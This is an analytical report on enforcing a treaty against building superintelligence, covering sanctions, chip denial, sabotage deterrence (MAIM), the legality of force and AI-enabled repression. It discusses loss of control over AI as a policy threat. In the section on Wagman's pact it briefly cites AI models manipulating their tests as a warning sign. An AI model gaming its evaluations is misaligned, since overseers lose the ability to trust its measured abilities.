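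*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) suggests, from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, that a credible threat of sanctions can also halt a nuclear programme that has already begun, if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Treaty members should therefore announce their penalties clearly in advance, so that nobody starts a project because they underestimated the risk.

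The growing membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the end of the Cold War, among other changes, may also explain part of the decline in new programmes. But reviewers in a roundtable published by the scholarly forum ISSF found the emphasis on sanctions in Miller's later book persuasive.

Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Gulf states all have reasons to want advanced AI, but all depend on the United States for trade, security or chips. On this evidence, a credible threat of sanctions would probably keep most of them from starting a project the treaty forbids. The threat would be less likely to deter China, which depends on the United States much less, or the United States itself, since no other country has similar leverage over it.

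### Cutting off chips

Treaty members could also withhold the things that an AI project needs. Such penalties are more closely aimed than a trade embargo, but they differ greatly in how soon they would hurt:

| What members withhold | When it would hurt | Who would hardly notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | At once | A state with enough chips of its own |
| Access to foreign AI models | At once | A state with good models or downloaded copies |
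| New chips | When the project outgrows its existing stock | A state with a large stock or its own factories |
| Spare parts and repairs | Gradually, as equipment fails | A state that has stored spares |
| Chipmaking equipment | Probably after years | A state that already has the chips it needs |

If a tenth of a violator's working chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, a stock of 100,000 would fall to about 95,000 after six months and 73,000 after three years. Refusing to supply spare parts would therefore barely slow a six-month breakout, but could seriously hamper a project that took a decade.

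Chip denial is more useful against states that never joined. MIRI proposes refusing them chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for a violation, so their computing capacity would shrink as their existing chips wore out or became obsolete. Members would also restrict non-members' supplies of raw materials for AI hardware and ban imports of their AI services, which might otherwise undercut companies that follow the rules. States that join would get access to members' chips for permitted uses.

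A member that cheats is in a stronger position, because it could buy chips legally while it belonged to the treaty. The draft's cap on chip production would not affect the millions of chips members already own.

The effect of sanctions also depends on who controls the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. If China cheated, the United States and its allies could cut it off from most foreign chips and machines, as they partly do already. If the United States cheated, the companies with the most leverage would be TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the memory chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. All three governments rely on American military protection, so they seem very unlikely to agree to an embargo.

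A threat to cut off technology also gives other countries a reason to stop depending on it. In 2026, the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its latest models, then reversed the order. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, executives warned that the episode could undermine the US campaign to sell American AI abroad, while China was promoting freely downloadable models as a way to stay independent. Clear treaty rules on when members may cut off a country would probably cause less alarm than a sudden order from one government, but each use of the penalty would still make the next one weaker.

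### A model from banking

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact in which the U.S. and Chinese governments would only have to agree on a few catastrophes that both want to avoid, such as losing control of an AI that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. They wouldn't need to trust each other or share many values.

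Under Wagman's proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs rather than set a permanent speed limit on AI development. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that both governments prefer to comply.

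The earlier article *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) explains where the costs could come from. It argues that AI is more like finance, where banks compete across borders and no single bank can keep criminals out of the system. It considers nuclear arms control the wrong model because governments built the bomb in identifiable facilities, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world.

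FATF has no courts or police. Experts review each country's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more carefully or turn them away. Much of the penalty comes from private companies protecting themselves, so it doesn't require a separate decision by every government. For AI, Wagman suggests panels of public and private experts who would judge results rather than technical methods. Countries and companies that met the standards would get trust, cooperation and access to markets, while the rest would be at a growing disadvantage. A US-China understanding would be essential, but Wagman wants a wider group such as the G20 to apply the pressure.

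Publicly listing violators, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for countries with weak money-laundering controls, could work well against a country that lets its AI companies ignore the rules. Such a country usually wants foreign customers and investors, and it can satisfy the reviewers by regulating properly. FATF's record with great powers is less promising. In 2016, it gave the United States its lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but never listed the country. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but didn't blacklist it.

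FATF is also slow, because it normally gives a country about a year to improve before listing it. That delay is acceptable for weak banking laws, but in that time the 100,000 seized chips would reach 10^26 FLOP twelve times. Using Wagman's warning signs would start the process earlier, although governments could argue about whether a sign had appeared, as the disputed estimates of Anthropic's research speed-up suggest.

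The pact would do nothing about repression. Wagman expects the United States and China to keep disagreeing about surveillance and censorship, and leaves both subjects out so that they don't prevent an agreement on catastrophic risks.

### Can anyone sanction a great power?

Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions seldom weaken the military potential of an important power. Large economies can find other suppliers, make more at home, and retaliate. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine for years under some of the broadest sanctions ever imposed on a large economy. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. Within weeks, China and the United States reached a truce in which the United States suspended one of its own export rules for a year.

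Sanctions against either superpower would therefore be expensive for everyone who took part, and some countries would refuse. But if a treaty bound both the United States and China, sanctions could probably work against almost every other country. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A joint threat would be hard for any of them to ignore.

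### When the finish line is close

Even severe sanctions are less of a deterrent to a government that is close to succeeding. Suppose it values its chance of success at 100 units, and sanctions do it 5 units of harm a month until it gives up the project. It would then be better off stopping only if more than 20 months of work remained. With three years left, continuing would bring 180 units of harm, compared with 30 if the project needed only six more months.

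A government that succeeded in building superintelligence might also escape sanctions altogether, so imposing them late could make it hurry. MIRI acknowledges that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other governments might try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted this would work, they might abandon the treaty and join the race.

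*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a well-informed government would have no reason to make such a dash and would help enforce the ban, because its leaders would expect to die along with everyone else. The essay accepts that some leaders may see the odds differently, perhaps as a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and be reckless enough to try. Other powers would then have to deter them some other way, with force if necessary.

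This reply is convincing about leaders who share the fear, but sanctions have to work on those who don't.

Sanctions also have to stop when the violation does. If a government thinks they will continue whatever it does, they give it no reason to give up its project. Miller (2019) recommends making relief from nonproliferation sanctions prompt and meaningful, for example with government guarantees for companies that resume trade. Miller also advises against withholding relief until a country has changed its behaviour on many other issues. If an AI treaty used the same sanctions to punish both a training run and a crackdown on dissidents, a government that stopped the training would still face sanctions over the crackdown, so it would have less reason to stop.

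### Leaving instead of cheating

A government that wanted to avoid penalties could try to leave the treaty first. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. The draft also requires a departing state to give up its large clusters before it leaves, which would make its departure fairly harmless. A state that kept them could train AI models during the year that other countries had to respond.

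A state in a hurry might not wait out the notice period for leaving a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving immediately, claiming that the time served in 1993 counted toward the three months. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions even though North Korea had left the treaty, but it didn't give up its weapons.

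A state may also leave because it thinks another member is cheating. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. If a two-member council couldn't agree on whether a state had violated an AI treaty, the accuser might also withdraw, and that could end the treaty.

Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make leaving the treaty harder, though their draft requires none of them. New chips could have locks that disable them unless several countries keep approving their use. The United States and China could build switches into each other's large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment if its owner left the treaty.

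These arrangements have a large advantage over sanctions, because they could stop the training itself within hours or days. But they also carry a risk that an embargo doesn't, because hospitals, banks and armies may come to depend on the chips. A government that could switch off its rival's clusters would then have a powerful weapon in any crisis, even one unrelated to AI.

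## Would threats of sabotage or attack deter violators?

If sanctions are too slow, other states can try to disable a forbidden project by hacking its computers, cutting its power or bombing its data centres. A credible threat to do so might deter even a government that would accept almost any economic loss to finish the project, because the attack would make the project fail anyway.

### When the MIRI draft allows force

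Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets any member take "protective actions" against another member, a private group or a non-member, including a state that has left the treaty. The member needs credible evidence that the target is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to. It may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military means. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, but they don't need the council's prior permission.

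The draft sets several limits:

- Force is a last resort, and outside emergencies the attacker must try measures such as sanctions first.
- The attacker must minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or resources, or for changing the target's government.
- It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
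- It must stop once inspectors certify that the forbidden work has ended, the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the relevant chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

The Executive Council reviews every attack afterwards. If it finds an attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions or make the attacker give up chips. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provides a stronger check, because its fifteen-member council could condemn an attack by majority vote and would report to all the treaty's members.

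The grounds for an attack are also broad. The draft treats any unauthorised run over its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so a secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP might qualify, even though the limit is only a tripwire. Only the requirement that an attack be necessary and proportionate would protect such a project.

Members also promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate. As written, this seems to bind the target too, if it is a member. The United States would be very unlikely to keep that promise after a Chinese missile had hit a data centre in Virginia.

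Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave threats of sabotage or attack implicit. They prefer to state the threats explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty, and because writing down the conditions for using force may make it harder to abuse. They particularly want to deter leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

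Governments might threaten sabotage or attack even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they already have reason to. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

If China learned that an American company was close to building superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project, because it would be in danger whether the United States kept control of the system or lost it. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff may arise by default.

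Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe steps. The last column gives each step's likely status under international law, which matters if an attacker wants other states to support it.

| Step | What it could involve | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing details of a rival's AI project | No general ban |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training | Probably violates the target's sovereignty |
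| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | May count as force if it does physical damage |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centres with missiles or explosives | Illegal unless in self-defence or authorised by the Security Council |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI | As for a physical attack |

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge. Neither superpower can destroy all of the other's missiles in a first strike, so whoever attacks can expect devastation in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the attacker values victory at more than

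(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of disarming the rival, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails to do so. Take I = 10 and D = 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, victory has to be worth more than 122. If it has a 1% chance, victory has to be worth more than 100,000. The more terrible a nuclear war would be, the less tempting it is to start one.

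The paper finds no such restraint in a race to build human-level AI, because a government that waits may still suffer a disaster caused by its rival. In this model, the point at which a government deploys its AI doesn't depend on D, so even a government that expects a catastrophe may race.

MAIM is meant to provide the missing restraint by threatening to stop the project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that the superpowers were safe because neither could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to carry one out.

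Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they meant the nuclear comparison mainly as a teaching aid, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel. The Iran parallel also answers Wildeford's objection, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that states couldn't reliably retaliate or even tell who had attacked them. Sabotage can stop a project, and the risk of it can discourage one, even if nobody finds out who was responsible.

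But if sabotage only stops the project, a violator has little else to lose. Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others point out that a government loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals destroy it. Suppose success is worth 100 and the wasted investment costs 10. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 91%. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, also doubts that losing the project would be enough to deter a determined government.

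Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can help even when it fails to deter. A government that ignores it must spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to other states. These effects would slow the project and give rivals better grounds for tougher action, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the threat would deter violators.

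### Would rivals recognise the danger in time?

A government can't stop a project it doesn't notice, and hidden sites are hard to find. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government could also mistake ordinary work for a dash for superintelligence and attack needlessly. If real dashes are rare, most alarms could be false. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a dash each year, and intelligence services would notice 80% of dashes but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About three quarters of their alarms would then be false.

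Hendrycks and Khoja rightly reply that poor intelligence would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. But a government that has threatened to attack is under more pressure to act on bad intelligence.

They propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Abecassis argues that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are of months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

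It may be hard to tell when a company has crossed the line, since AI can take over research gradually. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less. Mazarr thinks there is no obvious threshold, because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

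Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a laboratory could hand its research to AI over several months without any visible event.

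A treaty could set a clearer limit, because inspectors can check whether a training run has exceeded 10^24 FLOP far more easily than spies can judge how independent a rival's AI researchers have become. Threats of force therefore seem more useful for backing up a treaty than for replacing one. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, since they expect mutual threats to persuade governments to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

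If AI progress is slow and uneven, as Mazarr describes, MAIM may also be unnecessary, because no country would gain a sudden advantage that rivals would have to start a war to prevent. Wildeford makes a similar point about how close the United States and China are in AI. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research is some evidence against counting on gradual progress, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most of the research.

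### Would an attack stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects very vulnerable because data centres are large, hot and hard to hide. Security at most AI companies is also lax, and an attacker could block the supply of advanced chips. Moving everything underground would take years and a lot of money.

Mazarr doubts that either superpower could stop the other without using nuclear weapons, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Partial success might not be enough. If China's chips could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in about 80 days, destroying half of them would stretch that to 160 days, and destroying 90% to a little over two years.

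Bombs also destroy chips more reliably than they destroy models, because a developer can save copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume training from the latest one. Covert sabotage could spoil the copies too if nobody noticed it in time.

Fear of attack would encourage governments to protect their data centres. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening them, and also recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient. These measures would make a surprise attack less tempting, but treaty inspectors would struggle to monitor hidden and scattered data centres.

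MAIM instead depends on AI projects staying exposed. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other, which kept nuclear deterrence working.

### What bombing did to Iran's nuclear programme

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and the results give some idea of what to expect. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept expanding the programme.

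In June 2025, Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years, though a leaked early assessment by US military intelligence had put the delay at a few months. Around the start of March 2026, the United States and Israel began a second, longer campaign.

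The physical damage has lasted. In October 2026, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence of Iran repairing the sites hit in either year, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

But Iran's most valuable material may have survived. Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. That is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, by the IAEA's yardstick of about 42 kilograms per weapon. Experts quoted in August by ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have it. According to ynet's Hebrew edition, American intelligence believed that Iran could still reach the large store at Isfahan,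 and some experts thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

Iran responded to the 2025 attacks by suspending cooperation with inspectors, so nobody outside Iran can check the condition of the bombed sites or the uranium. A year later, Iran still hadn't told the IAEA what had happened to them (Murphy, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, 2026). The agency described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). In September, a report raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

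The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program but left outsiders knowing less about it. The same could happen with AI, since a saved model is even easier to move and hide than uranium. The threat of attack had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, although it may have helped dissuade the country from building a bomb.

Other cases had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly put far more effort into enriching uranium. In 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors, who had left just beforehand and didn't return for almost four years. But when Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. An attack seems less likely to end a programme that doesn't depend on one large building, such as a superpower's AI industry.

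### Drones against data centres

The war with Iran also tested how well data centres survive an attack. The day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

More than six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline and that customers had permanently lost access to anything stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. An attacker can therefore do lasting damage to an undefended data centre without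 advanced missiles, using drones that cost much less than the data centre.

Amazon as a whole barely slowed down. It told customers to move to its data centres in other regions and still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A government with dozens of data centres could probably also carry on after losing three. But the attacks hit commercial cloud sites, so they don't show how much damage a defended AI project would suffer.

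The strikes have already affected decisions about where and how to build data centres. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge complex in the Emirates, but by September it had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates are considering underground data centres, which would be harder for bombers and treaty inspectors to reach.

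### Would the target hit back?

Iran retaliated with drones, which hit countries that had not launched the attack. The United States and China could do each other far more damage. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

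Hendrycks and Khoja think the race causes most of this danger and that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. A government could begin with a minor cyberattack to show it was serious, giving its rival a chance to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that both a race and a regime of mutual threats raise the risk of nuclear war, but leaves open which raises it more. It also predicts that the threats will work only for a while, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what each side has to watch and attack.

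The risk of war affects whether anyone believes the threat. Suppose a project has a chance r of causing a global catastrophe, and an attack has a chance s of preventing this and a chance w of starting an equally catastrophic war. Attacking makes sense only if r × s is greater than w. A leader who thinks r is 10% and s is 50% should attack only if the chance of such a war is below 5%. For a leader who thinks r is 1%, and the same s, the limit is 0.5%. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is therefore credible only if the target knows its rivals are very worried about superintelligence.

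Against most other countries, w is much smaller. If the United States and China both supported the treaty, few governments would doubt that the two could destroy a forbidden data centre, and few would expect to win a war over it. Force, like sanctions, is a serious deterrent for almost every country except the United States and China, the two most likely to build superintelligence.

### When would an attack be legal?

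The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two main exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Under Chapter VII, the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace.

Many lawyers accept that a state may also act before an attack if the attack is imminent and nothing else would stop it. But training an AI model is not an armed attack, and a rival would find it hard to show that one was imminent. When Israel bombed Osirak, it claimed to be defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

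Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Article XII also cites Article 51 and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Both positions stretch present law considerably. The moral argument is stronger than the legal one, because a country that waited for a superintelligence to attack might have no chance to defend itself.

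A treaty could change the law somewhat among its members if they consented in advance to attacks on their own forbidden projects. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, though the Union has never sent troops under that clause. Lawyers disagree about how far such advance consent can go, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A state that never joined the AI treaty would keep its full legal protection against attack.

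The Security Council could authorise an attack on a state that has not joined the treaty. It has already described the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat to international peace, and it could take the same view of superintelligence. It would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so it could never authorise an attack on the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Scher and colleagues accept that states will protect themselves whatever the law allows. But an attacker would lose support if most governments considered the attack illegal, and those governments might be less willing to join the treaty.

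### Could force prevent authoritarian misuse?

MAIM directly targets one kind of authoritarian misuse, the attempt to dominate other states. If the United States, China and Russia can each sabotage the others' projects, none of them can easily gain a monopoly. Smaller countries get less protection, since most of them couldn't carry out such an attack and would depend on a great power to do so. That power might also use the threat of sabotage to keep its own lead.

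Foreign bombing would be a poor way to stop a coup. The coup may be over before another government has decided what to do, and the plotters could rely on AI already running in their own country.

States can't claim self-defence when they use force to stop repression, because a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens is not attacking another state. Article XII doesn't cover repression and forbids attacks that aim to change a regime. In 2005, UN members accepted that the Security Council may act when a state fails to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. Surveillance can be part of such crimes, but it usually falls well short of them.

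The moral case for an attack is also weaker when the target is surveillance rather than superintelligence. Attacking a superintelligence project could protect everyone, including people in the country under attack. Bombing a data centre to stop surveillance would endanger the people it was supposed to help, and might cut off their hospitals and banks. It probably wouldn't work, because surveillance can run on so few chips that they fit in an ordinary room. After the attack, the government could also portray its critics as helpers of a foreign enemy.

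Threatening force over repression could also make superintelligence harder to control. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army, and the NATO air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya had been wrong to disarm. If authoritarian rulers expect the treaty's members to attack them for repressing their own citizens, they have a reason to keep their chips, hide them and refuse inspections.

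## Can a treaty stop governments using AI for repression?

A ban on superintelligence would prevent states from using it to dominate other states, and would deny aspiring dictators the most capable assistance possible. But it would do almost nothing for people whose governments already use today's AI to watch them.

### What a halt would leave in place

A halt would reduce domination more than any other kind of misuse, although a country can also pull ahead with weaker AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country exploits new sources of power first, files patents on an unprecedented scale, or shapes international rules in its own favour. The MIRI draft would hold both superpowers to the same training limits, so neither could gain much by building better models. But either could still put existing models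 into more weapons and factories.

A halt would also make it harder to seize power, but existing AI could already weaken an important safeguard. Soldiers and police may refuse orders, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government also has to avoid antagonising them too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Both restraints weaken as machines take over their work.

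South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours parliament voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn. A force of drones and software would have followed those orders unless somebody had designed it not to. A cap on AI training doesn't limit how many drones or copies of the software an army can have.

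Surveillance needs even less computing than scanning messages. A typical face recognition program uses roughly 25 billion operations to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers it can compare with other faces. Suppose a city has 100,000 cameras and each captures one face a second. Processing these faces takes 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and checking each one against a watchlist of a million people adds about 10^14. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, three H100s could do all of this. A system five times less efficient would still fit within the sixteen chips the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

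### Three obstacles

A treaty against repression would therefore need rules about how governments use AI, and three things make such rules hard to enforce.

The first is that the violator is also the enforcer, and the police won't shut down their own surveillance system. The violation may be easier to discover than a secret data centre, because the victims are witnesses. Human Rights Watch, for example, obtained and took apart an app that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used to flag people for investigation. Its 2019 report found that the app treated avoiding the front door or using too much electricity as suspicious. The report gave other governments good evidence, but it didn't give them a way to make the police stop.

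Other governments also have little to gain from making them stop. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that human rights treaties don't create the exchange of benefits that trade and disarmament treaties do. Under a trade agreement, each country lowers its barriers in return for access to the others' markets, so it has a reason to complain if the others cheat. Under a disarmament treaty, each state has an interest in the others keeping their promises. If China secretly trains a superintelligence, people in Brazil are in danger, but if China reads its own citizens' messages, Brazil loses very little and could lose a lot of trade by objecting.

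The last obstacle is that forbidden uses look like ordinary policing. Human rights law already has a test for telling them apart. According to Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), states must restrict practices that they can't show to be necessary, proportionate and lawful, so bans on mass surveillance would apply existing law rather than create new duties. Judges can use this test because they hear evidence about a particular case, but an inspector can't tell from a server whether a search was proportionate.

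A ban could use a simpler rule, such as a limit on how many people the police may search for. At a July meeting in Geneva described in Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants noted that a use of AI can become unacceptable because of its scale. But a government could stay under such a limit and still track the country's twenty best-known dissidents. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining what is clearly allowed and what is clearly forbidden, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This could work between governments that want a clear rule, but a government that wants to watch its opponents has good reason to keep the grey area large.

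### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty on AI and human rights already exists, though it isn't yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. In the preamble, the signatories oppose using AI "for repressive purposes in violation of international human rights law", including through unlawful surveillance and censorship.

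Parties must make sure AI activities are consistent with human rights, let people complain to an authority about violations, and assess risks throughout an AI system's life. They must also try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. Few other AI agreements cover the seizure of power.

By October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Israel and Ukraine, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratification in the first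 nine days of November. Even if four more countries ratified it in December 2026, it couldn't take effect before 1 April 2027.

China and Russia haven't signed the convention, so it largely leaves out the countries whose surveillance most worries human rights groups. Because China took no part in the drafting, it could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

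The obligations are also weak for countries that join. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect human rights law, but a government conducting surveillance would normally decide for itself whether national security is at stake. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, calls the convention's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubts that they can be enforced effectively, according to SecurityWeek.

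The convention doesn't ban any use of AI. *AI governance through global red lines* describes it as including a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights, but the text only requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban". A government can comply by assessing its own face recognition system and finding no need for a ban.

The convention is enforced mainly through reports and discussion. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each also appoints its own oversight body, which must be independent and impartial. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's text, under which parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention sets no fines or trade penalties, and a party can leave with about three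 months' notice.

A court could do more, but it also needs a government's cooperation to enforce its rulings. In 2019, Moscow police used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

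### The European Union's bans

The EU has gone further than the convention by banning some uses. Its AI Act forbids social scoring, subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and some uses of biometric data. It also forbids police from relying solely on someone's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

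The rules for governments are less strict. Police may not normally use live face recognition in public places, but they may use it to look for missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or to find suspects in serious crimes, usually after a judge or another independent authority approves. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security or defence, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. Participants at the Geneva meeting wanted stronger prohibitions and fewer loopholes.

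Hungary soon tested the bans. In March 2025, its parliament passed a law that let the authorities forbid Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil liberties groups argued that this use of face recognition violated the Act. Whether it was legal depended partly on when police ran the search, because the Act bans live identification but allows police to search recorded images under certain conditions. If officers photograph a march and run the search an hour later, lawyers can argue about which rule applies.

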